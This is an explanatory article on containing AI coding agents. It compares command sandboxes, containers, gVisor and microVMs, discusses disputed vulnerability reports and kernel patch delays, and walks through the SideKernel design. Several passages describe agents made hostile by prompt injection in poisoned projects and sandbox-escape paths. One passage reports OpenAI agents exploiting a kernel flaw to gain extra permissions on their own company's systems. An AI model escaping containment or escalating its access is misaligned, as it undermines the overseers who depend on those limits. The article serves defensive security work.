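Companies and researchers disagree about which of these weaknesses need an urgent fix. Google classed both Antigravity findings as valid vulnerabilities but lowered their severity because it considered them difficult to exploit. It said that exploiting the macOS sandbox finding would require an attacker to deceive the user, or the user to trust a project containing a prompt injection. Google had not patched either vulnerability when The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* covered them in July.

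Google's reasoning is common in security. A flaw that an attacker can use against any computer on the internet is more urgent than one that requires a victim to open a particular project, so a company handling many reports has good reason to deal with the easier attacks first.

Pillar responds, according to The Next Web's summary, that trusting a poisoned project is the everyday risk that coding agents introduce. Developers routinely ask agents to examine unfamiliar code, and the agents read documentation, bug reports and dependencies as part of that work. Developers who work only on private projects are less exposed, but those projects usually still contain other people's packages.

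Anthropic treated a comparable condition differently in June, when it issued an advisory for CVE-2026-55607, a Claude Code flaw that let code run outside the macOS sandbox. According to GitLab, exploiting the flaw reliably required the user to download a malicious project containing a prompt injection and run Claude Code on it. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) nevertheless records a high severity score of 7.7 out of 10, which already accounts for the need for particular conditions and some user involvement.

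The comparison weakens the idea that a flaw is minor if exploiting it requires a poisoned project. It doesn't prove that Google's rating was wrong, because the two companies were rating different flaws. In July, Antigravity had two known unpatched flaws, and the safest response for users was to keep unfamiliar projects away from the agent or run the agent in a separate environment.

A newer dispute concerns Claude Code's extension for the editor VS Code. A security researcher says its approval window can show a path that appears to be inside the working folder when the actual file is elsewhere. 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, writes that Anthropic closed the researcher's report as informational. Anthropic had strengthened the command-line version, but the researcher says the extension remained unpatched in version 2.1.322. The user has to approve the change, which supports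 a lower rating, but approval offers little protection if the window omits the file's real location, which the user needs to make the decision.

### Anthropic and the Cowork report

On Windows, Claude Cowork ran Claude's code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The security company Armadin told Anthropic on March 20 that it could gain full control inside that virtual machine and remove its network restrictions. Anthropic replied four days later that the report did not qualify as a vulnerability because the attacker already needed to be running code on the host computer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026).

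Anthropic's position fits the purpose of the virtual machine, which the company says is to keep a misbehaving Claude away from everything except the folders the user has shared. Malicious code already running on the host can generally read the user's files without going through Cowork, so controlling the virtual machine adds little to what the attacker can do to the host.

Armadin was more concerned that Cowork adds a virtual machine to office computers. Local virtual machines used to be mainly a tool for developers, and security software has trouble monitoring activity inside them. An intruder could therefore use Cowork's machine to run commands and send data with less chance of detection. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and says that Cowork's activity logs, which administrators can collect afterwards, are not the same as live monitoring.

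Like Pillar, Armadin has a commercial interest, since it is developing a platform that simulates attacks. Its advice is still reasonable for companies that manage many computers. Those that don't need Cowork can uninstall Claude Desktop, which removes the background service. The others can restrict which programs may run and watch for signs of tampering with Claude's files.

Anthropic has the stronger argument on whether an agent's code can get out and harm the host, because Armadin's attack started on the host. Armadin's objection matters more to a company trying to detect an intruder who has already got in. Anthropic now runs Cowork sessions on its own servers by default, but existing desktop installations can still run them locally. For people who run them locally, an attack that begins inside the virtual machine is more worrying. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running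 riot* describes one that reached files on the host Mac.

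## What containers and virtual machines add, and what they still depend on

Containers and virtual machines give untrusted code a separate environment with its own files, programs and settings, which the command sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex do not. They can also run the whole agent, not only its commands.

A container is an isolated set of processes that shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, run by software on the host, with its own kernel, called the guest kernel. A microVM is a virtual machine with only a few simulated devices. gVisor, a tool from Google, adds a user-space kernel to a container. This ordinary program does much of a kernel's work, so most requests from the container never reach the host's kernel.

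Willison (2026) recommends a guide by Luis Cardoso that sorts sandboxes for AI in the same way. The guide also covers WebAssembly and similar systems, which confine code within a single program. These don't suit a coding agent well, because it needs a shell, compilers and package managers.

### One file request in four designs

Suppose the npm install script from the earlier example tries to open package.json, the file in the project folder that lists the project's dependencies. The agent needs this file, so all four designs have to allow access to it, even though it is on the host's disk. An attempt to read the user's login keys should fail in all four, unless the user has shared the folder that holds them.

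In a container, the script opens a file with the same system call it would use outside, and the host's kernel handles the call. Namespaces give the container its own view of the disk, which includes the project folder but not the rest of the user's files. The kernel looks up the file in that view, checks the script's permissions and opens it. A seccomp filter usually blocks some kinds of system call, but it has to let programs open files. Podala Narasimha (2026) warns in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a security framework for agents on servers, that a single kernel flaw is enough for code to escape from a container.

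A container shares the host's kernel, so it has no second kernel to start or keep in memory and starts about as quickly as an ordinary program. According to *Security*, a guide from the cloud provider Catalyst Cloud, sharing the kernel makes containers more lightweight than virtual machines but also less secure.

Gravi (2026), in *Containers Are a Security Boundary (some assembly required)*, calls engineers' frequent claim that containers are not a security boundary "technically defensible but practically sloppy", because people who make it rarely say what they are comparing containers with. A container is a clear improvement on running the same code directly on the host. Gravi agrees that a kernel exploit escapes a container when it would not escape a virtual machine, and lists three flaws that affected correctly configured containers. Two of them, CVE-2019-5736 and CVE-2024-21626, were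 in runc, the program that many container tools use to start containers, rather than in the kernel, so a user who updated only the kernel would have stayed exposed to both.

On a Mac, tools such as Docker Desktop run Linux containers inside a Linux virtual machine, because the containers need a Linux kernel. The script's system call goes to that virtual machine's kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw there gains control of the virtual machine but not of the Mac. The attacker would still gain access to the other containers in the virtual machine and to every folder the user has shared with it, which may be much more than one project. On a Linux laptop, the same container would share the laptop's kernel.

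With gVisor, the script's system call goes to gVisor's kernel, a confined user-space program on the host. The kernel looks up package.json, then gets the file from the host through a helper process or the few system calls it is allowed to make itself. An attacker who exploits a flaw in this kernel gains control of the confined program and usually needs another flaw to reach the rest of the host. This is why *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* describes gVisor as a two-layer sandbox.

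The extra layer makes some work slower. In 2019, Young and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container. Opening and closing a file stored outside the sandbox took 216 times as long. gVisor's developers have since rewritten much of its file handling, so the second figure is out of date, but Podala Narasimha still lists slower system calls as gVisor's main drawback. Installing npm packages and compiling code involve opening thousands of small files, so gVisor would slow a coding agent more than a program that mostly calculates. gVisor runs only on Linux, so Mac users would need a virtual machine to run it.

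In a virtual machine, the guest kernel handles the script's requests. If the file is on the machine's own simulated disk, the guest kernel requests numbered blocks of data from it. A program on the host reads those blocks from one large file that stands in for the disk, without needing to deal with file names or folders. But package.json is in a folder on the host, so the user has to copy the project into the virtual machine or share the folder. If the user shares it, the guest kernel passes the file's name to a program on the host, which opens the real file.

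Two pieces of host software keep the virtual machine separate from the host. The hypervisor uses processor features to keep the guest out of the host's memory. Another program simulates the disk, network card and other devices. A full virtual machine may also have a simulated graphics card, sound card and USB ports, and the guest can interact with the code that simulates each one.

A microVM handles the request in the same way but leaves out most of the devices. Firecracker is the microVM software that runs customers' code on two of Amazon's cloud services. Agache and colleagues at Amazon reported in 2020 that it had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a widely used program for full virtual machines. Firecracker could start an application in under 125 milliseconds and added about 3 MB of memory per virtual machine, compared with about 131 MB for QEMU,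 not counting the guest's own memory.

These figures come from Firecracker's own developers and describe servers. They are still useful for comparing the designs, but they don't predict how a microVM will perform on a laptop. They also leave out KVM, the Linux kernel's hypervisor, which Firecracker relies on to run virtual machines and which had about 120,000 lines of code.

Firecracker needs a Linux host, but Mac software can use Apple's Virtualization framework, which lets a developer choose the simulated devices to build either a full desktop or a microVM. Kata Containers, also for Linux, starts containers inside small virtual machines so that people can keep using their container tools. Red Hat's *What are sandboxed containers?* describes this as an addition to the usual security features of containers.

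| Design | Kernel that answers the script | What a flaw in that kernel can give an attacker | Other software that must be secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container on Linux | The host's | Control of the host | The program that starts containers |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor's user-space kernel | Control of a confined program on the host | The host kernel's remaining calls and gVisor's helper process |
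| Full virtual machine | The guest's | Control of the virtual machine | The hypervisor and many simulated devices |
| MicroVM | The guest's | Control of the microVM | The hypervisor and a few simulated devices |

### What a separate kernel changes

A flaw in the host's kernel can give code in a container control of the whole computer. The same flaw in a guest kernel gives the code control of a virtual machine, which may contain only the project and some development tools. According to teaching notes from Rutgers University, an attacker who takes over the guest's kernel can do damage only within that virtual machine. To go further, the attacker needs a flaw in other software, such as the hypervisor or a simulated device.

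University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* calls a virtual machine a "materially stronger boundary" than a container, partly because the flaws that let code escape a container don't let it escape a virtual machine. This advantage depends on where the boundary is, so it holds even if the guest runs the same version of Linux with the same flaws.

Docker Sandboxes run each agent in its own microVM and give it full administrator rights there. Such rights would be alarming on the host, but these apply only inside the microVM, so the agent can install system packages without gaining any rights on the host. Each sandbox also has its own store of downloaded container images, which uses more disk space but means that sandboxes don't share files through it.

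A virtual machine still depends on the host's kernel, which does work on the guest's behalf. Code in a microVM cannot make system calls to that kernel, and in that sense Prasakis is right to argue that the code cannot reach it, but mistakes in the kernel's work for the guest can still affect the host. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw, disclosed in October and since fixed, that let a guest read host memory in a hardened commercial sandbox.

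MicroVMs are harder to compare with Seatbelt, the macOS framework that Claude Code and Codex use, than with containers. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but leaves the comparison with Seatbelt open, because Seatbelt enforces a detailed policy even though it shares the host's kernel. A strict Seatbelt policy that hides the user's credentials could protect them better than a microVM with access to the entire home folder. The microVM offers better protection against code that exploits the kernel.

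The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends using several layers, because any one can fail. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency wants agents always to run in a sandbox, but warns that they might find a weakness and escape. Its interim advice ranks isolation on four levels, from running the agent alongside other work with no isolation to giving it dedicated hardware. For particularly risky work, the NCSC recommends a disconnected environment with the necessary tools downloaded in advance.

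According to Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency wrote this advice for organisations in August 2026, and formal guidance will replace it. Individuals can follow much of it too, for example by running containers inside a virtual machine or setting aside an old laptop for the agent. Two of the 26 sandbox users in Prasakis's survey had a separate machine for AI.

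### Connections that add attack surface

A virtual machine with no connection to the host would be very secure, but a coding agent could do little useful work in it. The agent has to read the project, return its changes and usually download something. Each connection that allows this restores some of the attack surface that the separate kernel removed.

Shared folders are the hardest link between guest and host to avoid. The host program that serves the folder must interpret file names, permissions and links from the guest, and a mistake could expose files elsewhere on the host's disk. Firecracker's developers at Amazon gave the guest a simulated disk instead, because file systems are large and complex, and exposing one would open up much more of the host's kernel. Amazon can do this because its customers upload their code in advance. But a developer who edits a project alongside an agent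 usually wants each to see the other's changes immediately.

Even a perfect implementation would leave the shared files exposed. If the developer runs the agent's work outside the microVM, the handoff problem is the same as with a command sandbox.

Giving the guest network access requires a simulated network card and host software to carry the traffic, and it may let the guest contact other devices on the local network. Developers often need to connect from the host to the guest too, for instance to use the host's browser to view a website that the agent is building. The host then has to accept content from a server that untrusted code controls.

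A virtual machine needs a simulated graphics device to run a display, and a channel that carries data in and out to share a clipboard. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a warning from the security company Trail of Bits that "running with a display" adds exploitable attack surface. The company had tested an AI system against a virtual machine and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain an agent skilled at hacking. Coding agents that work in a terminal don't need a display, but the clipboard is harder to give up because people often paste error messages and screenshots into an agent's session.

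### SideKernel's compromises

SideKernel is a microVM sandbox for Macs that Prasakis designed to be easy to use. It currently supports only Claude Code. A program on the Mac uses Apple's Virtualization framework to start a small Linux kernel from the Kata Containers project with a set of Ubuntu files. SideKernel accepts only specific versions of both. A helper program inside the microVM connects the shared folder and detects when other programs open network ports.

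Prasakis assumes that a prompt injection or the model's own mistake may make the agent hostile, with full control inside the microVM. SideKernel is meant to protect the Mac's running programs and all files outside the shared folder. It is also meant to stop the agent from sending out the project's data or attacking other computers. Prasakis acknowledges that the design doesn't address these two aims equally.

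SideKernel applies the principle of blocking everything by default "selectively rather than absolutely", so that working in the sandbox feels like working directly on the Mac.

| What SideKernel shares | How it works | Risk that Prasakis lists |
|---|---|---|
| The current folder | Appears in the microVM automatically, with permission to write | The agent can read, change or destroy anything in it |
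| Other files on the Mac | The agent can request them, and the user approves each request on the Mac | None |
| The clipboard | Text goes in both directions, and images go into the sandbox | None |
| Network ports | A port opened in the sandbox becomes available on the Mac automatically | A hostile agent can expose malicious services to the Mac |
| Installed packages and settings | A save command keeps them for later sandboxes | None |

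Prasakis concedes that sharing the current folder automatically goes against standard security practice, but Claude Code already has access to that folder when it runs on the Mac. Starting SideKernel in a project folder exposes only that project, while starting it in the home folder could expose almost everything the sandbox is supposed to protect.

A feature can be unsafe even if no risk is listed for it. For example, a user might copy a command from the agent's session and paste it into a terminal on the Mac, where it would run outside the sandbox. SideKernel starts a new microVM each time, which would normally remove malware from the previous session, but a user who saves an infected setup with the save command brings the malware back. Podala Narasimha recommends a separate temporary sandbox for each session, to stop one session from contaminating another.

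SideKernel's network control is either on or off. When the user blocks the network, the agent can contact only Anthropic's servers, which it needs to run the model. The agent cannot undo the block without the user's approval. But the user cannot allow the npm registry alone, so installing the missing library in the example means opening the whole network. The install script could then send the project's source code to any address, though not Claude's login details, which SideKernel normally keeps outside the microVM.

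SideKernel also keeps no log of what the agent did or which addresses it contacted, so a user who suspects a theft would have little to examine.

Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. Prasakis tested it on only two kinds of Mac processor and one version of macOS, and bases the case for its security on its design. The design gives good reason to expect stronger protection against kernel flaws than a container offers, but it is little evidence that SideKernel's own code, including the code that shares files and forwards ports, is free of mistakes.

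Users also give up some compatibility. SideKernel runs Linux, so it lacks some Mac commands, and an agent inside it cannot test an app that needs macOS. Developers of Mac and iPhone apps may have to stay with Seatbelt.

### A comparison of features

Prasakis compared SideKernel with other microVM sandboxes that run on a Mac and give the user a command line. Six sandboxes met the criteria, including SideKernel, but VibeBox failed to start. Prasakis ran 23 tests on the other five, based on difficulties people reported in the survey.

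| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The tests measure features, not security. A sandbox passed a test if it had a built-in way to do something, such as paste an image or keep an installed package after a restart. Prasakis did not try to break out of any sandbox. Some passes may even mean a larger attack surface, since a shared clipboard earns points.

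Prasakis developed SideKernel and ran the tests. To limit bias, Prasakis fixed the criteria before testing, scored each test as a pass or a fail, and published the definitions so others could check the results. The choice of tests still favours SideKernel, because Prasakis used the same survey to choose the tests and to decide which features to build. Every test also has equal weight, so pasting an image counts as much as restricting the agent to approved websites.

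SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each failed four tests. The features Docker Sandboxes lacked were conveniences: copying text out of an agent's session, pasting images into it, reusing the Mac's existing Claude login and notifying programs in the sandbox when a file changes on the Mac. SideKernel also failed the file notification test, but its other three failures involved security. It could not show which websites the sandbox had contacted, limit access to selected addresses or store passwords for services other than Claude. A user who wants the agent to download packages without opening the whole network would be better off with Docker Sandboxes.

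## How a security fix reaches the machine, and where it is delayed

Command sandboxes, containers and virtual machines all rely on software in which people keep finding flaws. When the maintainers fix a flaw, the fix doesn't protect a particular computer until several other people have acted. The last of them is usually the user, who has to restart the machine.

The Linux flaw Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), which went through this whole process in 2026, let a program running under an ordinary user account take full control of the computer. FOSS Force (2026) reassured desktop users that an attacker would generally need them to do something first, such as open a malicious email attachment. This is less reassuring for people who use coding agents, since an agent may run strangers' code many times a day.

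### Six stages from flaw to fix

| Stage | Who controls how long it lasts | Copy Fail on an Ubuntu laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Present but unknown | Nobody, until someone finds the flaw | From 2017 |
| Reported privately | The finder and the maintainers | Until April 1, 2026 |
| Fixed in the source code | The maintainers of older versions, and the distributor | From April 1 |
| Shipped by the distributor | The user, or the automatic updater | A stopgap by April 30, fixed kernels afterwards |
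| Installed | The user, who has to restart | Within 24 hours of release, by default |
| Active after a restart | No further wait | Whenever the user restarted |

A distributor, such as Debian or Canonical (the company behind Ubuntu), combines the kernel with thousands of other programs to make a complete system.

Linux kernel developers hold back security fixes only briefly. According to the kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page, they release fixes for publicly known bugs immediately. If a bug is still private, the reporter or an affected party can ask them to delay a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, to allow time for testing and large rollouts. People who find a bug using AI must treat it as public from the start, because other researchers often find the same bug on the same day.

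The kernel's security team works only on getting bugs fixed and leaves it to the reporter to tell distributors, who prepare their own updates through a separate private mailing list. The team advises reporters not to contact that list until the maintainers have accepted a fix. Distributors appear to have had no warning of Copy Fail.

The fix entered the main kernel source on April 1, according to Borecraft's *CVE-2026-31431 · "Copy Fail"* (2026). The people who found the flaw published the details and a working exploit four weeks later, on April 29. Kernel versions before 6.18 still had no fix that day, according to a message on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). Many distributors, including Debian, use those older versions. Debian's two latest releases at the time had kernels 6.1 and 6.12, and fixes for both followed.

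Apple and Microsoft write and distribute their own operating systems, so their customers don't have to wait for a separate distributor. Microsoft releases most Windows fixes together on the second Tuesday of each month, which makes updates easier to plan but can delay a finished fix by several weeks.

Users control only the last two stages. Ubuntu checks for security updates every 24 hours and installs them automatically by default, according to Stanescu (2026) in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail)...*. But the old kernel keeps running until the computer restarts. If the owner closes a laptop every evening but never restarts it, it can run a vulnerable kernel for months with the fix already on its disk.

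A kernel's version number doesn't always show whether it has a security fix. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026) warns that distributors may add a fix to an older kernel without visibly changing its version. It recommends reading the distributor's own notice and checking that the update is both installed and in use.

### What a published fix reveals

Anyone can read changes to the Linux source code. A fix shows which lines were wrong and how the maintainers corrected them, which may be enough for a skilled reader to work out how to exploit machines that don't have the fix yet. Windows and macOS don't publish most of their source code, but researchers can compare the program files from before and after an update, which takes more work. AI is making both methods easier.

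Maintainers sometimes try to gain time by publishing a fix without mentioning its importance. When Copy Fail became public, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim realised the fixes were insufficient and shared another patch the same day. Kim followed the usual practice for Linux networking code, posting the change openly and telling only a closed group of security engineers how serious the flaw was. Somebody else noticed the change, understood it and made the flaw public within about a week.

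The danger to a user can begin when the fix appears in the source code, before any official warning. Distributors and users may also overlook fixes that are made quietly.

### Fixes that nobody marks as security fixes

A fully updated computer can still lack a published fix. One reason is that many distributors keep an older kernel version for years and add selected fixes to it from newer versions. If nobody has marked a change as a security fix, the distributor may not select it.

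Kernel developers normally assign a CVE only after the fix is in a stable release. The kernel developer Greg KH wrote in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (2026) that this usually takes a month or so, although anyone can ask for a CVE sooner. The CVE's description is taken directly from the programmer's note on the change. For Copy Fail, the note described removing complexity that had "no benefit" and did not indicate that the old code let any user take over the machine.

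The Copy Fail notice was also easy to miss among so many others. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431 (GCVE-0-2026-31431)* counts 7,143 records from the kernel's CVE team in 180 days, or about 40 a day. The team assigns so many because almost any kernel bug could turn out to be exploitable, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* page. The team also admits there that it misses some fixes, and advises people to take every released change, not only those with a CVE.

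Emily Shepherd, writing on the same mailing list, argued that the kernel's own teams should coordinate the response to serious flaws instead of leaving it to whoever reported them. Greg KH replied that the teams are separate groups of volunteers, and that sending every report through a tiny central group would slow repairs. He responded to the complaint that the process seemed hostile by asking who it was hostile to, and whether that meant distributions that do not follow the stable kernel releases.

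The advice to take every change is sound because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a security fix, but it would not have been enough for Copy Fail. A distributor that had taken every stable release of kernel 6.12 would still have had a vulnerable kernel on April 29, because none of those releases contained a fix.

Other software also receives security fixes that are not labeled as such. Anthropic's March repair to Claude Code's network sandbox was one example, and Apple sometimes adds entries to its security notes weeks after releasing an update. Users who install every update for a supported version get these fixes without needing to know what each update contains.

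### Fixes that never reach an older release

The other reason is that a fix for the newest version may never reach an older one, even if the older version still receives updates. The older code may differ so much that the fix has to be rewritten, and the distributor may decide that the flaw is not worth the work.

Debian publishes a page for each flaw that shows the status of every release. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-31611* and *CVE-2026-31432* both listed Debian 13 as fixed and Debian 12 as vulnerable, even with its newest security update installed.

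Both flaws are in ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the kernel that most laptops never run, so "vulnerable" on these pages doesn't mean that an agent's code could reach the flaw. A newer release can also be vulnerable when older ones are not. Debian's *CVE-2026-31435* listed Debian 13 as vulnerable and Debian 11 and 12 as fixed, a label Debian also uses for releases that never contained the faulty code.

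Sometimes a fix exists but requires a subscription. LWN reported that the first protection against Copy Fail for Ubuntu 14.04 to 20.04 was available only with Ubuntu Pro, Canonical's extended support service. Ubuntu Pro is free for up to five machines (*USN-8575-1*), so for most individuals the obstacle was not knowing they had to sign up.

Apple warns in its documentation that older versions of macOS don't receive fixes for every known security problem. Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and computers that still run it must be enrolled in the company's extended programme to get security updates.

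Kernel developers stop taking responsibility for a version's flaws once its support ends. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, makes administrators responsible for keeping their systems up to date, and on a personal computer the administrator is usually the owner. The kernel team assigns no CVEs for flaws that exist only in unsupported versions, so a search of the CVE catalogue may make an unsupported kernel look safer than it is.

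The practical choice for an agent user is the newest release that the computer and its essential programs support. An older release can still be reasonable if it receives security updates, but the user should check the distributor's page on any serious flaw rather than rely on a message that no updates are available.

### What an agent user has to update

Updating the operating system covers only part of the software that confines an agent. The other parts often have their own update systems.

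| What to update | Where fixes usually come from | Common cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Host kernel and the rest of the operating system | The system's updater | The user postpones the restart |
| Virtualisation software | The system's updater or the product's own | A virtual machine keeps running on the old version |
| Container runtime, the program that starts containers | The distributor or a product such as Docker Desktop | The user updates only the kernel |
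| Guest image, meaning the files that a virtual machine or container starts from | The image's supplier, or updates inside the guest | The user keeps reusing an old image |
| Agent program | The agent's own updater | The user installed it by hand |
| Packages in the project and the user's tools | The package manager | The project requires exact old versions |

People who use virtual machines have at least two kernels to maintain. Qubes OS runs programs in separate virtual machines, and in *Mitigating Copy Fail CVE-2026-31431*, a discussion among its users, one of them explains that switching off the faulty feature on the host does not affect the kernels inside the virtual machines. The same applies to an agent's microVM. SideKernel, for instance, accepts only a specific guest kernel, so its users may have to wait for a new version of SideKernel to fix the guest kernel.

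The libraries and tools in a container image can be just as old. Downloading a newer image doesn't change an existing container, so the user has to create a new container from that image.

The agent program deserves the same attention as the operating system, as the Claude Code flaw that redirected file edits on macOS showed.

### How many known flaws are open at once

A simple formula shows how much the speed of updates matters:

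N = λW

Here λ (lambda) is the number of relevant fixes per year, W is the average delay in years, and N is the average number of known flaws still unfixed on the machine at any moment. A fix is relevant if it repairs a flaw that the agent's untrusted code could reach. The delay runs from the day the flaw or its fix becomes public until the fix is active on the machine.

Suppose 50 relevant fixes are released a year, each for one flaw, and each takes 14 days to become active. These numbers are invented for the example. The delays add up to 700 days of exposure a year, and dividing by 365 gives an average of 1.9 open flaws at any time.

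If fixes arrive at random times, the chance that at least one flaw is open at a given moment is 1 − e^(−N), where e is about 2.718.

| Invented example | 14-day delay | 2-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation of N | 50 × 14/365 | 50 × 2/365 |
| Average number of open flaws | 1.9 | 0.27 |
| Chance that at least one is open | About 85% | About 24% |

Even a fairly attentive user can average a 14-day delay. If updates install at once but the user restarts only every four weeks, a fix that arrives at a random time waits two weeks on average to take effect. Restarting every four days would cut the average to two days.

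Real fixes often arrive in batches. If the same 50 fixes came in 12 evenly spaced monthly batches, the machine would have at least one open flaw for about 46% of the year with a 14-day delay and 7% with a 2-day delay. Batching would not change the average number of open flaws, which would still be seven times as high with the longer delay.

If 5 of the 50 fixes never reach the user's release, the machine gains 5 more unpatched flaws each year. Restarting sooner doesn't fix them, but moving to a release that has the fixes does.

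The formula treats all flaws alike, although one with a public exploit may be more dangerous than ten that nobody knows how to exploit. It also leaves out zero-days. Copy Fail was in Linux for about nine years before anyone reported it, and during that time it would have added nothing to N, however quickly the user installed updates.

### Switching off what the machine does not need

Copy Fail was in algif_aead, a kernel module that lets ordinary programs use the kernel's encryption code. A module is a part of the kernel that the system can load when needed. Few programs need this one, since most have their own encryption code.

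Canonical could therefore protect Ubuntu users before it had fixed kernels ready. Ubuntu's *USN-8226-1* (2026), published the day after the disclosure, announced an update that stopped the system from loading the module. The flaw was still in the kernel files, but untrusted code couldn't reach it once the module was unloaded from memory. Canonical planned to lift the block after releasing the fixed kernels.

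Stanescu warned that some programs might not be able to switch to other encryption code once the module was blocked, and that programs already using it might need a restart. iwd, a program that manages wireless connections, is one of the few that rely on this part of the kernel, according to a later message on the Openwall list. The maintainer has since accepted a change that marks the whole feature as deprecated, meaning programs should stop using it.

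The block also did nothing on systems where the feature is built into the kernel instead of loaded as a separate module. It failed silently there, according to the University of Tartu HPC instructions, so an administrator might have thought the machine was safe. Those systems needed a startup setting and a restart instead.

E2B, a company that runs agents' code in Firecracker microVMs, had never included the vulnerable feature in its guest kernels. Srnka (2026), in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*, explains that agents didn't need it. Srnka is E2B's head of engineering and was promoting its product, but the reasoning is sound because an attacker can't exploit code that the kernel doesn't contain.

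Canonical's block helped only after the flaw became public, while E2B's guest kernels were safe from Copy Fail even when it was a zero-day. Removing unneeded features is one of the few ways to protect against undiscovered flaws.

Most people won't build their own kernel, but they can choose a sandbox with a small guest kernel, uninstall services they don't use and keep seccomp filters on. Srnka advises companies that run untrusted code in containers to keep blocking the feature with seccomp even after installing the fix, because almost no legitimate program uses it.

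### The catalogue of exploited flaws

With about 40 kernel CVEs a day, nobody can treat every one as an emergency. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which covers flaws that attackers have already used. CISA added Copy Fail on May 1, two days after the disclosure, and gave federal agencies until May 15 to act, according to the entry reproduced by GCVE.

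Attackers use only a small share of known flaws, but they often start quickly. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that established the catalogue, reported that less than 4% of all CVEs had been publicly exploited. Of those, 42% were in use on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days. The figures are several years old, but they show the value and limits of fast updating. A user who took two days to install each fix would have been in time for half of the exploited flaws, compared with a quarter for a user who took 28 days.

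In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that asks agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and lets them postpone the rest. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* reports that the deadline can now be as short as three days. According to ExecutiveGov, urgency depends on whether the machine is exposed to the public internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can fully automate the exploit, and how much control the attacker would gain.

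A home laptop scores low on the first of these, because computers on the internet usually can't connect to it directly. But an agent that downloads packages brings outside code onto the machine without that kind of connection. The laptop's user should treat a listed flaw that gives a local program full control as urgent, even if the standard advice gives servers priority.

AI agents may also exploit flaws themselves. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* that OpenAI's agents used a Linux kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362, to gain extra permissions on the company's own systems. CISA added the flaw to the catalogue in August.

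The catalogue is most useful for deciding which updates can't wait. If a pending update fixes a listed flaw, the user should restart that day, or stop running the agent until they have time to restart. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is much weaker evidence that an update can wait, since CISA can only add a flaw after someone has detected its use.

### Fast updates and bad updates

Updates can cause problems too. LWN carried a notice about an Ubuntu security fix for python-apt, a library that helps Python programs manage packages. The fix gave the library a version number that broke Python's rules, so Canonical had to issue another update. The original flaw could only make the library crash, so for some users the fix may have caused more trouble than the flaw.

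An update system can also have security flaws. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-11386* (2026) describes one in the program that connects a computer to Ubuntu Pro. A malicious or tampered reply from the subscription server could add a package source chosen by the attacker, and the computer might then install software from it. Canonical gave the flaw a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. An attacker would have had to control or alter the server's replies, which is much harder than publishing a package on npm.

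The source of an update matters when deciding how fast to install it. Apple, Microsoft and the Linux distributors control what goes into their updates and test them before release, though mistakes still get through. Public package registries accept new versions from a huge number of people, and an attacker who steals one developer's login can publish malware that looks like an ordinary update, as the tampered LiteLLM and Cline releases did.

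The best policy is to install operating system and virtualisation updates within a day or two, and to hold back routine new versions of packages for a few days. Some package managers have a setting for this delay. A one-day wait would have avoided both those attacks, which were over within hours. Delaying all 50 fixes in the invented example by a day would raise the average number of open flaws by only 0.14. Waiting works because security companies scan new packages right away, so it offers less protection against malware they miss.

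A package update that fixes a serious flaw shouldn't wait that long. The user can check the project's official security notice and install the exact version listed there, instead of letting the agent fetch the newest one. Agent programs fall between the two groups because their developers control the releases, but an attacker may find a way to publish one, as happened with Cline.

Preparing for a broken update makes it easier to install updates quickly. Backups protect the user's files, and Ubuntu normally keeps the previous kernel so the user can start the computer with it if the new one fails. The old kernel still has its security flaws, so the agent should stay off until a working fix is available.

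## How AI bug-finding changes the number and use of flaws

Updates remove only the flaws that somebody has found and fixed. How much each fix helps depends on how many flaws remain undiscovered. If the kernel contains a few hundred serious flaws, maintainers could fix most of them and leave attackers little to find, but with tens of thousands, an attacker who loses one can soon find another. Security researchers argued for years about how many there are, with little data. AI systems now find hundreds of flaws, which provides better evidence and makes the question more urgent.

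### Few flaws or many

In a 2014 talk at the Black Hat security conference, the researcher Dan Geer asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense. He proposed that the US government outbid every other buyer of newly discovered flaws and publish them all, so that software makers could fix them. The plan depended on flaws being sparse, because if they were dense, the government would spend a lot of money and hardly reduce the number left.

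Earlier evidence gave some support to the view that flaws are sparse. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) studied OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found that reports of flaws in its oldest code became less frequent over seven and a half years, as they would if the flaws were running out.

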